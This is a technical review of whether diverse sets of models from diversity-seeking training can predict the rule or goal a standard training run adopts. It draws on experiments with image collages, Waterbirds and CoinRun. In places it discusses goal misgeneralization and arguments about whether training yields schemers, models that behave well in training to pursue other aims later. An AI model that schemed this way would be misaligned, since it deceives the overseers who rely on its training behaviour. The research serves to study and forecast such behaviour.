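# Whether hypotheses from diversity-seeking training predict the goal a standard training run adopts

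## What theory says about order, simplicity and fit

A machine learning model can often do equally well in training by following any of several rules, or by pursuing any of several goals, that lead to different behaviour only in situations the training left out. If colour and shape both indicate the right label in every training image, for example, a classifier can rely on either of these cues, and only an image in which they conflict shows which one it uses. The designer usually intends one particular rule or goal, and a different one that does about as well in training is a proxy.

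A standard training run optimises the task's loss or reward and nothing else. Diversity-seeking training also rewards models for differing from one another, so it yields a diverse set of models that fit the same data in different ways. The rules or goals of these models are candidates for what a standard run would learn. They could help a forecaster predict a model's behaviour before training it, but only if the standard run's rule is among them and something shows which one it is.

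Diversity-seeking training produces its candidates in an order. Some look simpler than others, and some may fit the training data slightly better. Order, simplicity or fit could in principle identify the candidate that a standard training run adopts, and for each of them theory answers part of the question before anyone trains a network.

### Order of discovery

Some diversity methods train models one after another. Model 1 trains on the task loss alone, so it is a standard run. Each later model trains on the task loss plus a penalty for resembling any earlier model. If other standard runs match model 1, that shows only that standard runs match each other, which anyone can check without a diversity method by changing the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices).

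Later positions carry some information, but less than it seems. Suppose 90% of standard runs adopt rule A, 9% adopt a near-copy of A, and 1% adopt a quite different rule B. A penalty strong enough to keep model 2 from adopting A will probably also rule out the near-copy, leaving B in second place. Model 2 adopts the easiest rule to find among those sufficiently unlike the first, which may not be the second most probable rule.

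Other methods train all the models at once. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, minimise

$$\sum_i R_i + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \delta_{ij}(h^k)$$

where $R_i$ is the training loss of model $i$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\delta_{ij}(h^k)$ measures how closely models $i$ and $j$ agree, at training example $k$, about which changes to the input would change the output. Swap the labels of models 3 and 7 and the sum is the same. Only their different starting weights tell the models apart, so a candidate's number in such a set is an accident.

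The order in which a single standard run picks up cues matters because learning one cue can slow the learning of another. In a classifier with the usual logistic loss, each example's effect on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{z})$, where $z$ is the score the network already assigns to the right answer. At the start, $z$ is near 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once a quickly learned cue has raised $z$ to 5, the factor is about 0.007, so a slower cue that points to the same answers learns at roughly a seventy-fifth of its original rate and may never catch up.

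*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 forum post, provides terms for this possibility. Under high path dependence, features learned early "screen off" later ones that would do the same job, and small changes in the training procedure alter the final model. Predicting which rules the model ends up with then requires reasoning through training stage by stage, because no static property of the finished rules, including simplicity, is enough. Under low path dependence, training ends in about the same place whatever the model learned first, because better circuits later replace the early ones. The post takes no position on which description is right, and one commenter sensibly objects that the answer probably varies between training processes.

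More recent work confirms that the training path affects the resulting network, but does not establish whether it affects which rule the network adopts. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that tiny perturbations in an initial "chaotic" phase reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect fades rapidly as training continues. They measured divergence in the weights, in the loss along the line between two networks, and in the internal activations. Two networks can differ on all three measures and still apply the same rule to every distinguishing input, meaning an input on which two candidate rules call for different behaviour. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points to a more basic difficulty. Gradient updates do not commute (A then B can give a different result from B then A), the optimiser retains information about past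 gradients, and the field has no agreed diagnostic that separates these influences from the order of the data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question which parts of the starting point training erases, and studies small image networks because they make a thorough sweep of settings feasible.

So the order in which a run learns its cues could well be informative, but a diverse set of hypotheses does not include that information. Researchers would have to watch the early stages of a standard run to observe it.

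### Simplicity

The most direct argument for ranking candidates by simplicity comes from Teney and colleagues. They start from earlier findings that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual method of making small weight adjustments on random batches of data) rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones that predict equally well. If so, a standard run learns the simplest solution, and any other solution in a diverse set is more complex. The simplest member of the set would then be the forecast of what a standard run learns.

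The argument is valid, but its conclusion is one of its premises. Teney and colleagues write that the default predictor is the simplest "by assumption of the simplicity bias". They also assume that a model relying on a simple feature implements the corresponding simple decision boundary.

One experiment offers indirect support for the idea that the default solution lies at the edge of the range of possible solutions. It used photographs of people engaged in six activities, where the background indicates the activity in training but is misleading in the test. The 64 models trained with the diversity penalty averaged 64.4% accuracy, against 62.0% for 64 ordinary ones. If diversity scattered models in all directions, one would expect as many to get worse as better, so the higher average fits this idea. The evidence is weak, though, because other penalties also raised the average. A penalty on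 the size of the models' gradients, which favours smoother functions and does not reward difference, raised it to 63.7%, and a penalty on the size of their outputs raised it to 64.3%.

A deeper argument explains why there should be a bias at all. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ask what happens if one sets a network's weights at random and looks at which function results. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions occupy vastly more of the weight space than others. Borrowing a result from algorithmic information theory, they argue that the probability of hitting a function $f$ obeys

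$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is an approximation to the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. With $a = 1$, a function that takes ten more bits to describe has a ceiling about a thousand times lower.

They tested this on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Such a network has 128 possible input combinations and can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions on them. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. Every function that appeared often had outputs that compress well when written as a string of 128 bits. The fitted curve implies that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

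For ranking candidates, what matters is how this carries over to trained networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, put it in Bayesian terms. Treat $P(f)$ as a prior and the training set $S$ as evidence. A function that gets every training example right has likelihood 1, and any other has likelihood 0. For two candidates that both fit perfectly, the evidence therefore cancels:

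$$\frac{P(f \mid S)}{P(g \mid S)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}$$

Hypotheses that fit the training data equally well differ only in their prior, which is the volume of weights that implements each one. If training behaved like random sampling from the weights that fit, ranking the hypotheses by this volume would show a forecaster which ones training is most likely to adopt. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) trained many networks to zero error, counted how often each function appeared, and compared the counts with the Bayesian prediction. The two agree closely "to first order", with second-order differences that depend on the optimiser.

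That is a strong result about why networks generalise, but it has several weaknesses as a tool for picking one candidate from a short list. It sets an upper bound on a function's probability but no matching lower bound, so a simple function can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives an example from RNA folding, which the same mathematics describes. Two symmetric folded shapes have the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, yet one is about 560 times more probable, because the other needs isolated single bonds that the chemistry rarely makes. Dingle and colleagues show that such cases cannot hold much of the total probability, since outputs lying $\Delta$ bits or more below the upper bound together account for at most about $2^{-\Delta+1}$ of it. But that limit describes a typical draw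 and gives no guarantee for the particular pair of candidates a forecaster is comparing.

A candidate also usually corresponds to a whole class of functions. "Go to the end of the level" specifies what an agent does in the situations that matter for the comparison but leaves much of its other behavior open. The number of functions grows with complexity about as fast as the probability of each one falls. Mingard and colleagues found that in their standard small network, the total prior probability was almost the same at every level of complexity. A complex rule that can be carried out in very many ways could therefore be as probable as a simple rule that can be carried out in few.

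The strength of the bias toward simple functions depends on the setup. Teney and colleagues state that changing the architecture, hyperparameters or seed has no effect on it, but Mingard and colleagues weakened it considerably by widening the spread of the starting weights in networks with tanh activations. They trained each network from 1,000 different starts on 64 of the 128 inputs. The most common result was typically simpler than the true function when the spread was narrow, whereas networks with a wide spread typically settled on something more complex. In both cases, "the default" was a long-tailed distribution over many different functions.

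### Which simplicity?

All this assumes we know what "simple" means, and papers measure it differently. Teney and colleagues count the linear pieces in the decision boundary. Valle Pérez and colleagues use compressed length, and report that other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula, correlate with it but differ in the regularities they recognise. It is easy to construct a case where two measures disagree. For an input of seven bits, "Are most of the bits ones?" and "Is the number of ones odd?" take about equally long to state. But a single flat boundary can separate the yes inputs from the no inputs for the first question, while the second needs more than one, and seven parallel boundaries are enough.

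*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, adds another measure, the number of parameters a goal needs. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent trained with the coin always at the far end of the level later runs to the end and ignores a coin placed elsewhere. The post suggests that "go to the end", which looks simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end", needs fewer weights to encode. In a space of three parameters, a goal that fixes one of them leaves a plane of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, and a search by small steps is more likely to reach a plane. The post acknowledges that this is a guess, and that policies, not goals, occupy volume in parameter space, so a simple goal might still need complicated behaviour. It also notes that "always travel right" would have done equally well in training, an example of the alternatives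 that hand-made lists of candidate goals tend to miss.

One commenter replied that it might be better to think about "kinetics rather than energetics". In chemistry, the most stable product of a reaction is often not the one that forms, because another forms faster. On this view, researchers should study which rule receives the larger gradient from small random starting weights, and the volume of the final solution matters less. Another example in the same post fits the reply fairly well. An agent scores points for chopping trees, which regrow faster when more of them are left standing. It first learns to chop indiscriminately and later to chop only when more than six trees remain, a pattern that held over 256 repetitions. The agent dropped the simpler behaviour because it earned less. If the two had earned the same, nothing would have pushed the agent away from the one it learned first.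 Measured basin sizes and parameter counts are relevant to whether volume or speed matters more, but the post itself reports no experiments.

Two preferences that could both be called simplicity might favour different motivations in a capable AI system. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that several quite different motivations could earn maximal reward, so which one training produces depends on implicit priors. A preference for few parameters might favour one general motivation, such as seeking reward, since it covers every context. A preference for fast computation might instead favour a collection of context-specific habits, which need less reasoning at each step.

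Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument that training will probably produce schemers (models that behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later) because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. They apply the same reasoning to a network learning to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. An astronomical number of functions fit those examples, and nearly all of them get new sums wrong. Counting functions therefore predicts that the network will fail on new sums, but in fact networks learn to add. They also argue that an appeal to simplicity does not rescue the argument, because the length of a description depends on the language used. If one chooses the language so that likely outcomes get short descriptions, calling an outcome simple only restates that it is likely.

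Several commenters replied that one should count parameter settings or programs instead of functions. A simple rule has more of these, since a short specification leaves more bits free to vary, so counting and simplicity are, as one of them put it, "two sides of the same coin". That seems right, and it is close to what Valle Pérez and colleagues measured. But the part of the criticism that matters for a list of candidates still holds, because the number of entries of some kind on the list is no evidence about what training will produce until each entry has a weight. The criticism that the argument is circular also holds unless the forecaster fixes the measure of simplicity before looking at the standard run.

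### Fit

Getting more of the training data right counts in a candidate's favour, and how to weigh that fit against bits of simplicity is a question for forecasts made from description length. Ties are harder. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, notes that the basic rule of learning theory, to choose a hypothesis with minimal training error, does not specify how to choose among several that share the minimum. This gap is harmless for that theory because its guarantees concern new examples from the same distribution as the old ones, where the tied hypotheses all do well. But the guarantees don't cover distinguishing inputs, which are exactly the ones this distribution leaves out.

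Gradient descent does break the tie, and in one setting mathematicians know how. A classifier can label every example correctly and still reduce its logistic loss by growing its weights, which makes it more confident. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. As they grow, the examples closest to the decision boundary come to dominate the gradient, and the boundary slowly turns so as to stay as far as possible from the nearest examples. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that for a linear classifier on data which a flat boundary can separate, the direction of the weights converges to the solution with the largest such distance, or margin.

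Suppose colour and shape both indicate the right label in every training example, and colour enters the network as a number twice as large. Each gradient step then moves the colour weight twice as far as the shape weight, and this two-to-one ratio is also the large-margin solution. Colour contributes 2 × 2 = 4 units to the score for every 1 that shape contributes, so the network follows colour when the two conflict. But if the colour in a test image is at a fifth of its usual strength, it contributes only 0.8 and the network follows shape. The learned rule is a blend of the two cues, so a list containing only "colour" and "shape" would not include it.

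The result in the example also depends on how the features are scaled. Multiplying all the shape numbers by four makes shape the dominant cue, though the data carry the same information. A deep network learns the scale of each feature, so there is no fixed scale to reason from. The extension of the theorem to deep networks covers only some architectures and guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point of the margin problem. There may be many such points, and the starting weights influence which one a run approaches. Convergence is also extremely slow. The remaining gap shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the gap left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. The argument does not apply to a squared-error loss, because that loss has a minimum at finite weights. The theorem also does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, where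 there are no fixed labels and the agent's behaviour determines which data it sees next.

Valle Pérez and colleagues doubt that effects of this kind explain much about generalisation, because quite different optimisers, including some that use no gradients, produce networks that generalise well. They are probably right about generalisation, but when two candidates are otherwise tied, a small bias in the optimiser may be the only thing that decides between them.

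### Why a diverse set is a different sample

The diversity term changes the distribution that the models come from, so the share of diverse models that use a feature doesn't reliably estimate the probability that a standard run will use it. For example, if 20 of 32 models use colour, it doesn't follow that a standard run has about a 60% chance of using colour.

Suppose a standard run adopts rule A with probability 0.99 and rule B with probability 0.01. If two models are trained with a penalty strong enough to guarantee that they differ, one will always adopt A and the other B. The same would happen if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, so B's frequency of one half in the set does not indicate how likely a standard run is to adopt it.

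Real diversity penalties are softer, and models trained with them keep some of the original preference. Teney and colleagues trained classifiers on images made of four blocks, each taken from a different dataset and each sufficient to give the label. Without the penalty, they trained 32 models in each of five repetitions, and all of them relied exclusively on the block of handwritten digits (MNIST). With the penalty, every set of 32 included models that used each of the other blocks. More models used the digits and the pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) than used the photographs of house numbers or of objects. The digits were therefore still over-represented, but a substantial share of the models used blocks that standard runs never used. Clothing was the second most used block, although Teney and colleagues rank house numbers as easier.

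*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the general problem. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, choosing its midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing its midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure. A standard run and a diversity-seeking run are two procedures for choosing from the same set of solutions, and a penalty that pushes towards a solution may make it easy to reach even if no practical number of standard training seeds would reach it.

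Joint training may not even achieve coverage, which requires that some candidate on the list behave like the standard run, because every model in joint training carries the diversity penalty. Teney and colleagues warn that with too many models, several may each implement a different part of one robust solution. The default solution could be split in the same way, leaving no single candidate that behaves like the standard run.

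In an idealised case, one could correct for the penalty and recover the original odds. If a pair of models is penalised equally for agreeing on A and for agreeing on B, the penalty cancels out, and the ratio of AA pairs to BB pairs across many repetitions is the square of the original odds. But this requires training to draw pairs in exact proportion to their penalised probability, and SGD matches Bayesian sampling only to first order even without a penalty. It also takes enough repetitions to see some BB pairs. At odds of 99 to 1, there is about one BB pair for every ten thousand AA pairs, so a few hundred standard runs would give the odds sooner.

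## Experiments that compare a diverse set with an ordinary run

Several research groups have trained standard models and diverse sets on the same data. They wanted a set that includes the rule the designer intended, so they mostly report how well its best member does. Their results also give evidence on whether the set includes the rule the standard model learned, which is what a forecaster needs. It generally does when the standard model depends on one dominant cue, but a small set can miss the rule when the model blends several cues.

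### Four-block collages

Teney and colleagues built collages of four blocks, each of which gives the label in training. The collages allow a clean comparison because the tests separate the cues. In each of four test sets, only one block still matches the label, and each of the other three shows one of its two classes at random. A model that relies only on the digit therefore scores near 100% on the digit test and near 50% (chance) on the other three.

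The best of 32 standard runs scored 99.7% on the digit test, while on the other three tests the best model scored between 50.0% and 51.2%. All 160 runs relied on the digit, so the chance that a standard run relies on another block is below about 2% (at 95% confidence).

Two later papers tried other methods on similar collages. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) kept a penalty on models that respond to the same changes in the input, and added a constraint that steers them towards changes that occur in realistic images. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which trains several output heads on one shared network and rewards them for statistically independent predictions on unlabelled data. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the best model in each set on each test.

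| Set | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Vehicles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 standard runs | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | Teney and colleagues |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | Teney and colleagues |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | Teney and colleagues |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models, larger images | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 | Lee and colleagues |
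| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 | Lee and colleagues |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 | Lee and colleagues |
| Gradient penalty plus realism constraint, 8 models | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 | Teney and colleagues, follow-up |

Every set contains a model that reads the digit, so coverage is complete at the level of whole blocks, but the match is imperfect. With 32 models, the best digit reader in the diverse set scored 95.6%, missing about one digit in 23, while the best standard model missed about one in 300. The follow-up paper found that a standard model uses only a few pixels of the digit. A candidate that reads other pixels passes the same test but would behave differently if someone altered the pixels the standard model uses. A forecaster would want to know how often a candidate and a standard run give the same answer on the same image, but the published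 accuracies don't show this.

A list can also achieve coverage in an uninformative way. When Teney and colleagues used the independence penalty without the realism constraint, they needed far more than 32 models before any of them picked up something outside the digit. Each model relied on one pixel or a handful, and technically these were different functions. Training the models one after another had failed similarly in the 2021 work, where each new model moved to another pixel of the digit and never to another block. An order of discovery taken from that sequence would have been a long run of near-copies of the default. (The earlier worry was that a strong penalty removes the near-copies. This penalty was too local to do so.)

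With the realism constraint, four models were enough to find all four blocks. Any number from 4 to 24 worked well, but the effect broke down above 24. This fits the theory, because the researchers had estimated that the collages vary along about 24 independent directions.

Teney and colleagues measured the difficulty of each block by training the same network on collages where only that block predicted the label. Its accuracy was 99.7% with digits, 89.7% with house numbers, 77.4% with clothing and 68.7% with vehicles. Digits rank first both by ease and by the number of diverse models using each block, and they are also what the standard runs use. The two rankings differ on second place, and the standard runs don't show which is right because none of them used a second block. One could test this by randomising the digits, leaving the other three blocks predictive, and seeing which one standard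 runs then use. So far, the collages provide one correct prediction on one dataset, and a random guess among four blocks would be right a quarter of the time.

### A plane with two obvious rules and a third

The simplest test of DivDis shows how a list can contain sensible candidates and still miss the default. Each input is a point with coordinates $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1. In the labelled data, class 0 fills the upper-left quadrant and class 1 fills the lower-right one. At least three rules fit perfectly:

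- the x-rule: class 1 if $x > 0$
- the y-rule: class 1 if $y < 0$
- the diagonal: class 1 if $x > y$

The unlabelled points are spread evenly over all four quadrants. The x-rule and the y-rule give opposite answers in the upper right and lower left, so they agree on half the points, as two independent yes-or-no predictions would if each were yes half the time. Lee and colleagues trained two heads and found that they came to rely on different features.

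The diagonal cuts each disputed quadrant in half. It agrees with the x-rule on the two labelled quadrants and half of each disputed one, or 75% of all points, and the same is true of the y-rule. On the disputed quadrants, where the forecast matters, each head agrees with the diagonal on half the points, so a forecast based on either head would be no better than chance.

A standard run should also learn the diagonal here. The average class 1 point is (0.5, −0.5), so a linear classifier that starts from zero weights initially gives $x$ and $-y$ equal weight. Swapping $x$ and $-y$ leaves the data unchanged, so later training favours neither, apart from sampling noise. The large-margin argument leads to the same conclusion, because with 500 labelled points, the nearest one is typically about 0.04 from the diagonal but only about 0.002 from the x-rule's boundary.

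Lee and colleagues describe the diagonal as the function that existing methods learn, and their measurements on a three-dimensional version of the task support this. They computed how strongly each model's output correlated with each of the three inputs. Independently trained models used a roughly equal mix of all three, while the DivDis heads came much closer to depending on a single input.

The default does appear during DivDis training, but it doesn't last. For about the first hundred iterations both heads mainly learn to fit the labelled data, and their boundaries resemble the standard solution. Then the pressure for independence takes over and they separate. A copy saved at iteration 100 would have given the forecaster the missing candidate. (So would a standard run, for less effort.)

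Training more heads also solves the coverage problem. Twenty linear heads trained on the same task spanned the boundaries consistent with the labels, including the diagonal. If the heads were evenly spaced across the 90-degree range, the one nearest the diagonal would be within about 2.4 degrees of it and agree with it on about 98% of the points.

All twenty heads fit the labelled data, so the forecaster needs another way to choose among them. Counting linear pieces in the boundary gives every head a score of one, and counting the inputs a rule uses wrongly favours the x-rule and the y-rule over the diagonal. Lee and colleagues call the diagonal the "simplest function learned by existing methods", but they don't say by what measure. The diagonal also sits in the middle of the range of solutions, whereas the case for ranking by simplicity depends on the default being at one end. Symmetry and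 margin do identify the diagonal, but both come from reasoning about the optimiser and the data, which doesn't require the list.

In one variant, the researchers added noise along $x$, so that the x-rule no longer fit the labels perfectly. Two DivDis heads still recovered the x-rule and the y-rule. A candidate can therefore be on the list without fitting the labels as well as the others do, so a forecaster would have to measure each candidate's fit separately.

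### When one cue dominates

The digit-and-vehicle task gives the opposite result. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a truck. In the test, the pairs are random and the vehicle determines the label. Standard training got no more than 50% accuracy, as expected of a model that uses only the digit, while the better DivDis head exceeded 75%. Heat maps showed that one head relied mainly on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so two heads were enough to cover the default here.

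The difference probably arises because digits are much easier to learn than vehicles, whereas $x$ and $y$ are equally easy. Rewarding independence pushes heads to rely on separate cues, so one head will probably end up close to the standard run if that run also relies on a single cue, but the heads are driven away from it if it blends cues. This explanation rests on two toy tasks, and real data probably falls somewhere between them.

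Waterbirds is closer to real data. Its images show waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Lee and colleagues used a version in which bird and background always match in training, so the background predicts the label perfectly. A standard run had an average accuracy of 60.5% and a worst-group accuracy, the lowest across the four combinations of bird and background, of 7.0%. Half of the usual test images pair a bird with the wrong background. If the standard run got all the matching images right, it must have got about 21% of the mismatched ones right. A rule based only on the background would get none of those. So the standard run relied mostly on the background and partly on the bird.

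With two members each, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy and the gradient penalty reached 33.4%. Two independently trained models reached 34.8%, so the penalty made no visible difference with only two models. The comparison was uneven because the gradient-penalty result comes from Lee and colleagues' own implementation, the method's inventors recommend dozens of models, and DivDis also used unlabelled images in which bird and background did not always match. Still, two methods meant to find diverse hypotheses produced very different pairs from the same labelled data, which suggests that the hypotheses in a set depend heavily on the method used to generate them.

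These scores measure how well each method found the bird, not whether its hypotheses included the one a standard run adopts. The 82.4% is the accuracy of the head that the researchers selected using 16 labelled test images. The head they rejected probably relied on the background, but the comparison doesn't report its accuracy. The gradient-penalty pair failed at the researchers' task but may well have stayed closer to what a standard run does.

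When correlations in the data are only partial, the diverse candidates may differ little from the standard model. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place to treat it, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For sick patients without a drain, the selected DivDis head had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.717 for standard training. For those with a drain, the AUCs were 0.902 and 0.904.

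Standard training may also have no single default for a diverse set to cover. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the test hospitals differ from the training hospitals, earlier researchers had trained ten full networks from different seeds and found that accuracy at new hospitals varied greatly. Teney and colleagues froze one of those networks and retrained only its final classifier. Standard classifiers then showed almost no variation across seeds, while the independence penalty produced accuracies both above and below the standard result. Most of the seed-to-seed variation must therefore have come from the earlier layers. A diverse set built on one frozen network is spread around that network's default, which can differ from the defaults of other networks. The experiments also compared only accuracy, and two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

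### CoinRun

The experiment that comes closest to a question about goals is in reinforcement learning. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels of the game *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple policy that always moves right, with random jumps. The researchers suggest that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, which supports that reading.

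Their alternative, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first learned from the training levels which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 of the new levels, mostly moving right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. From these data it produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and chose the coin, which supplied one bit of information. After 100,000 further steps of training on that hypothesis, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two hypotheses without a person choosing between them, collected it in 65.42%.

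So a list of two hypotheses apparently contained the goal that standard training had produced, which is encouraging for coverage. But the match is indirect, because the candidates are reward functions and the standard agent is a policy. A direct check would be to train an agent on the "right-hand end" hypothesis alone and see whether it also ignores coins and gets stuck at walls. The paper's comparison includes no such agent. Both "reach the end" and "always travel right" would explain the standard agent's behaviour at the wall, and the list doesn't separate them. The researchers also knew both rules in advance, because earlier work had made CoinRun a standard example of this failure.

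ACE is also proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues describe its inputs and outputs and say that it uses unlabelled data and diversification, but they don't explain how it generates its hypotheses. Outsiders can't rerun it to find out how often it produces this pair, or which hypotheses it would produce if set to generate five.

### How unlabelled data and list size change the candidates

DivDis and ACE both use unlabelled examples from the new conditions, and the choice of those examples changes the candidates. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied this effect with DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) D-BAT trains models one after another and rewards each new one for contradicting the earlier ones on unlabelled data. Its first model is a standard run, so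 the second model is the one of interest.

They returned to the plane, and assumed that the first model had learned the y-rule. They also used a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence. The second candidate then depends on where the unlabelled points lie:

| Unlabelled points | D-BAT's second candidate | Sequential DivDis's second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two disputed quadrants | The x-rule | The diagonal |
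| All four quadrants evenly | The y-rule with its answers reversed | The x-rule |

The lower-left entry looks odd, since a reversed y-rule gets every labelled point wrong. It arises because D-BAT wants disagreement everywhere, including on unlabelled points where the labelled data already settles the answer, and a strong enough penalty overrides the labels. Sequential DivDis wants agreement on exactly half the unlabelled points, and its boundary turns smoothly to achieve this. If $r$ is the share of unlabelled points on which the x-rule and the y-rule agree, the boundary lies at an angle of

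$$\beta(r) = \frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\left(\frac{1-2r}{1-r}\right)$$

to the horizontal. This gives 45 degrees at $r = 0$ (the diagonal), about 56 degrees at $r = 0.25$ and 90 degrees at $r = 0.5$ (the x-rule). The labelled data and the training method are the same throughout. Only the unlabelled points determine whether the diagonal, which Lee and colleagues say a standard run learns, appears on the list.

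The assumption about the first model also matters. If it had learned the diagonal, the x-rule and the y-rule would each disagree with it on a quarter of points spread evenly over the plane, which is the maximum for any straight boundary that fits the labels. Which of the two rules came second would then depend on the random seed.

Benoit and colleagues found the same sensitivity in images. On digit-and-vehicle pairs, D-BAT did best when the unlabelled pairs reversed the training correlation, and DivDis did best when they were random. Moving away from the best mixture lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and tuning the strength of the penalty did not recover the loss. When the unlabelled pairs all matched the training pattern, both methods fell to chance, since nothing in such data distinguishes one cue from the other. The effect was smaller on photographs of celebrities, where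 hair colour was the target and gender the misleading cue. When the unlabelled photographs were balanced instead of reversing the correlation, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, while sequential DivDis's rose from 84.8% to 86.1%.

More candidates did not reliably help either. On Waterbirds, going from two to five hypotheses left D-BAT's best at 57.1% worst-group accuracy and DivDis's best between 48.4% and 51.7%. With 64 heads, DivDis got worse. More candidates did help on the collages, where 96 models found the harder blocks better than 8 did, and on the plane, where twenty heads included a rule that two had missed. A longer list probably helps more when the extra members fill gaps between known cues, as they do on the plane, than when the missing rule is hard for the network to represent. The Waterbirds runs used the second-best pretrained network for each method, and switching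 from the best to the second-best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points across the datasets tested.

Even a long list of diverse hypotheses is not guaranteed to include an accurate one. Benoit and colleagues proved that for a set of $N$ unlabelled points there can be $2N-1$ labellings in which any two agree on at most half the points, and none matches the true labelling on more than half. For example, if the true labels of two points are 00, the labellings 01, 10 and 11 satisfy the condition, and none gets more than one label right. With 1,024 points there can be 2,047 such labellings. The proof holds for any target labelling, including the answers a standard run would give.

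Real methods do better than this because they search with a network, and some labellings are much easier for a network to learn than others. Benoit and colleagues checked that the network consistently learns the candidates from both methods. This is encouraging for forecasters, but the diverse set should use the same architecture and pretraining as the run it is meant to predict.

### Scoring candidates before the standard run

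The check for consistency relies on a score that comes close to a ranking. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, define the agreement score of a labelling $\tau$ as

$$AS(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{w_1, w_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,[f(x; w_1) = f(x; w_2)]$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the final weights of two networks trained on the same images and labels $\tau$ but with different randomness, and $x$ is a new image. The score is the share of new images on which the two networks give the same answer. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, sensible groupings of the categories scored high, and random labels scored near 0.5, the level expected by chance.

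They then searched for other labellings with high scores. Restarting the search from different points kept producing similar labellings, so they added a penalty for similarity, much as the other methods do for models. This produced a diverse list of candidates, each of which already has a score. One labelling seemed to sort the photographs by background.

Atanov and colleagues next used these labellings to choose training photographs on which a discovered labelling agreed with the human one, and test photographs on which the two disagreed. Standard networks failed the test. In a two-class task, a wrong answer on such a test photograph matches the discovered labelling, so the failure indicates that the networks had adopted the discovered rule over the human one. Atanov and colleagues conjecture that this works because their search finds the labellings the network is most likely to learn.

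Benoit and colleagues extended this using two architectures, a plain fully connected network and a ResNet-18, which is built for images. They chose two discovered labellings, one with a higher agreement score on the plain network and the other with a higher score on the ResNet. The training set contained only images on which both labellings matched the intended one. Judging by the scores, each architecture's standard run should adopt the labelling that scored higher on that architecture.

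An indirect test of the forecast used D-BAT's second model, which is trained to contradict the first on unlabelled images. In one condition, the intended labelling of those images was the exact opposite of the one the plain network favours, and unrelated to the one the ResNet favours. The second model would therefore learn the intended rule only if the first had adopted the plain network's favoured labelling. The plain network reached 89.2% accuracy and the ResNet 56.7%. With the roles reversed, the plain network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet rose to 77.0%, so all four results fit the forecast.

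This is the best evidence here that a score computed in advance can identify the rule a standard run will adopt, and it shows that this rule can change with the architecture. But the researchers chose labellings whose scores clearly differed, because they wanted to demonstrate something else, and they inferred the standard run's rule from a second model's accuracy. The score also can't be computed from the diverse set alone, because it takes two training runs per candidate, each on labels that pick out only that candidate. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would score every member of a diverse set, fix the ranking, and only then train standard runs and compare them on inputs where the members disagree.

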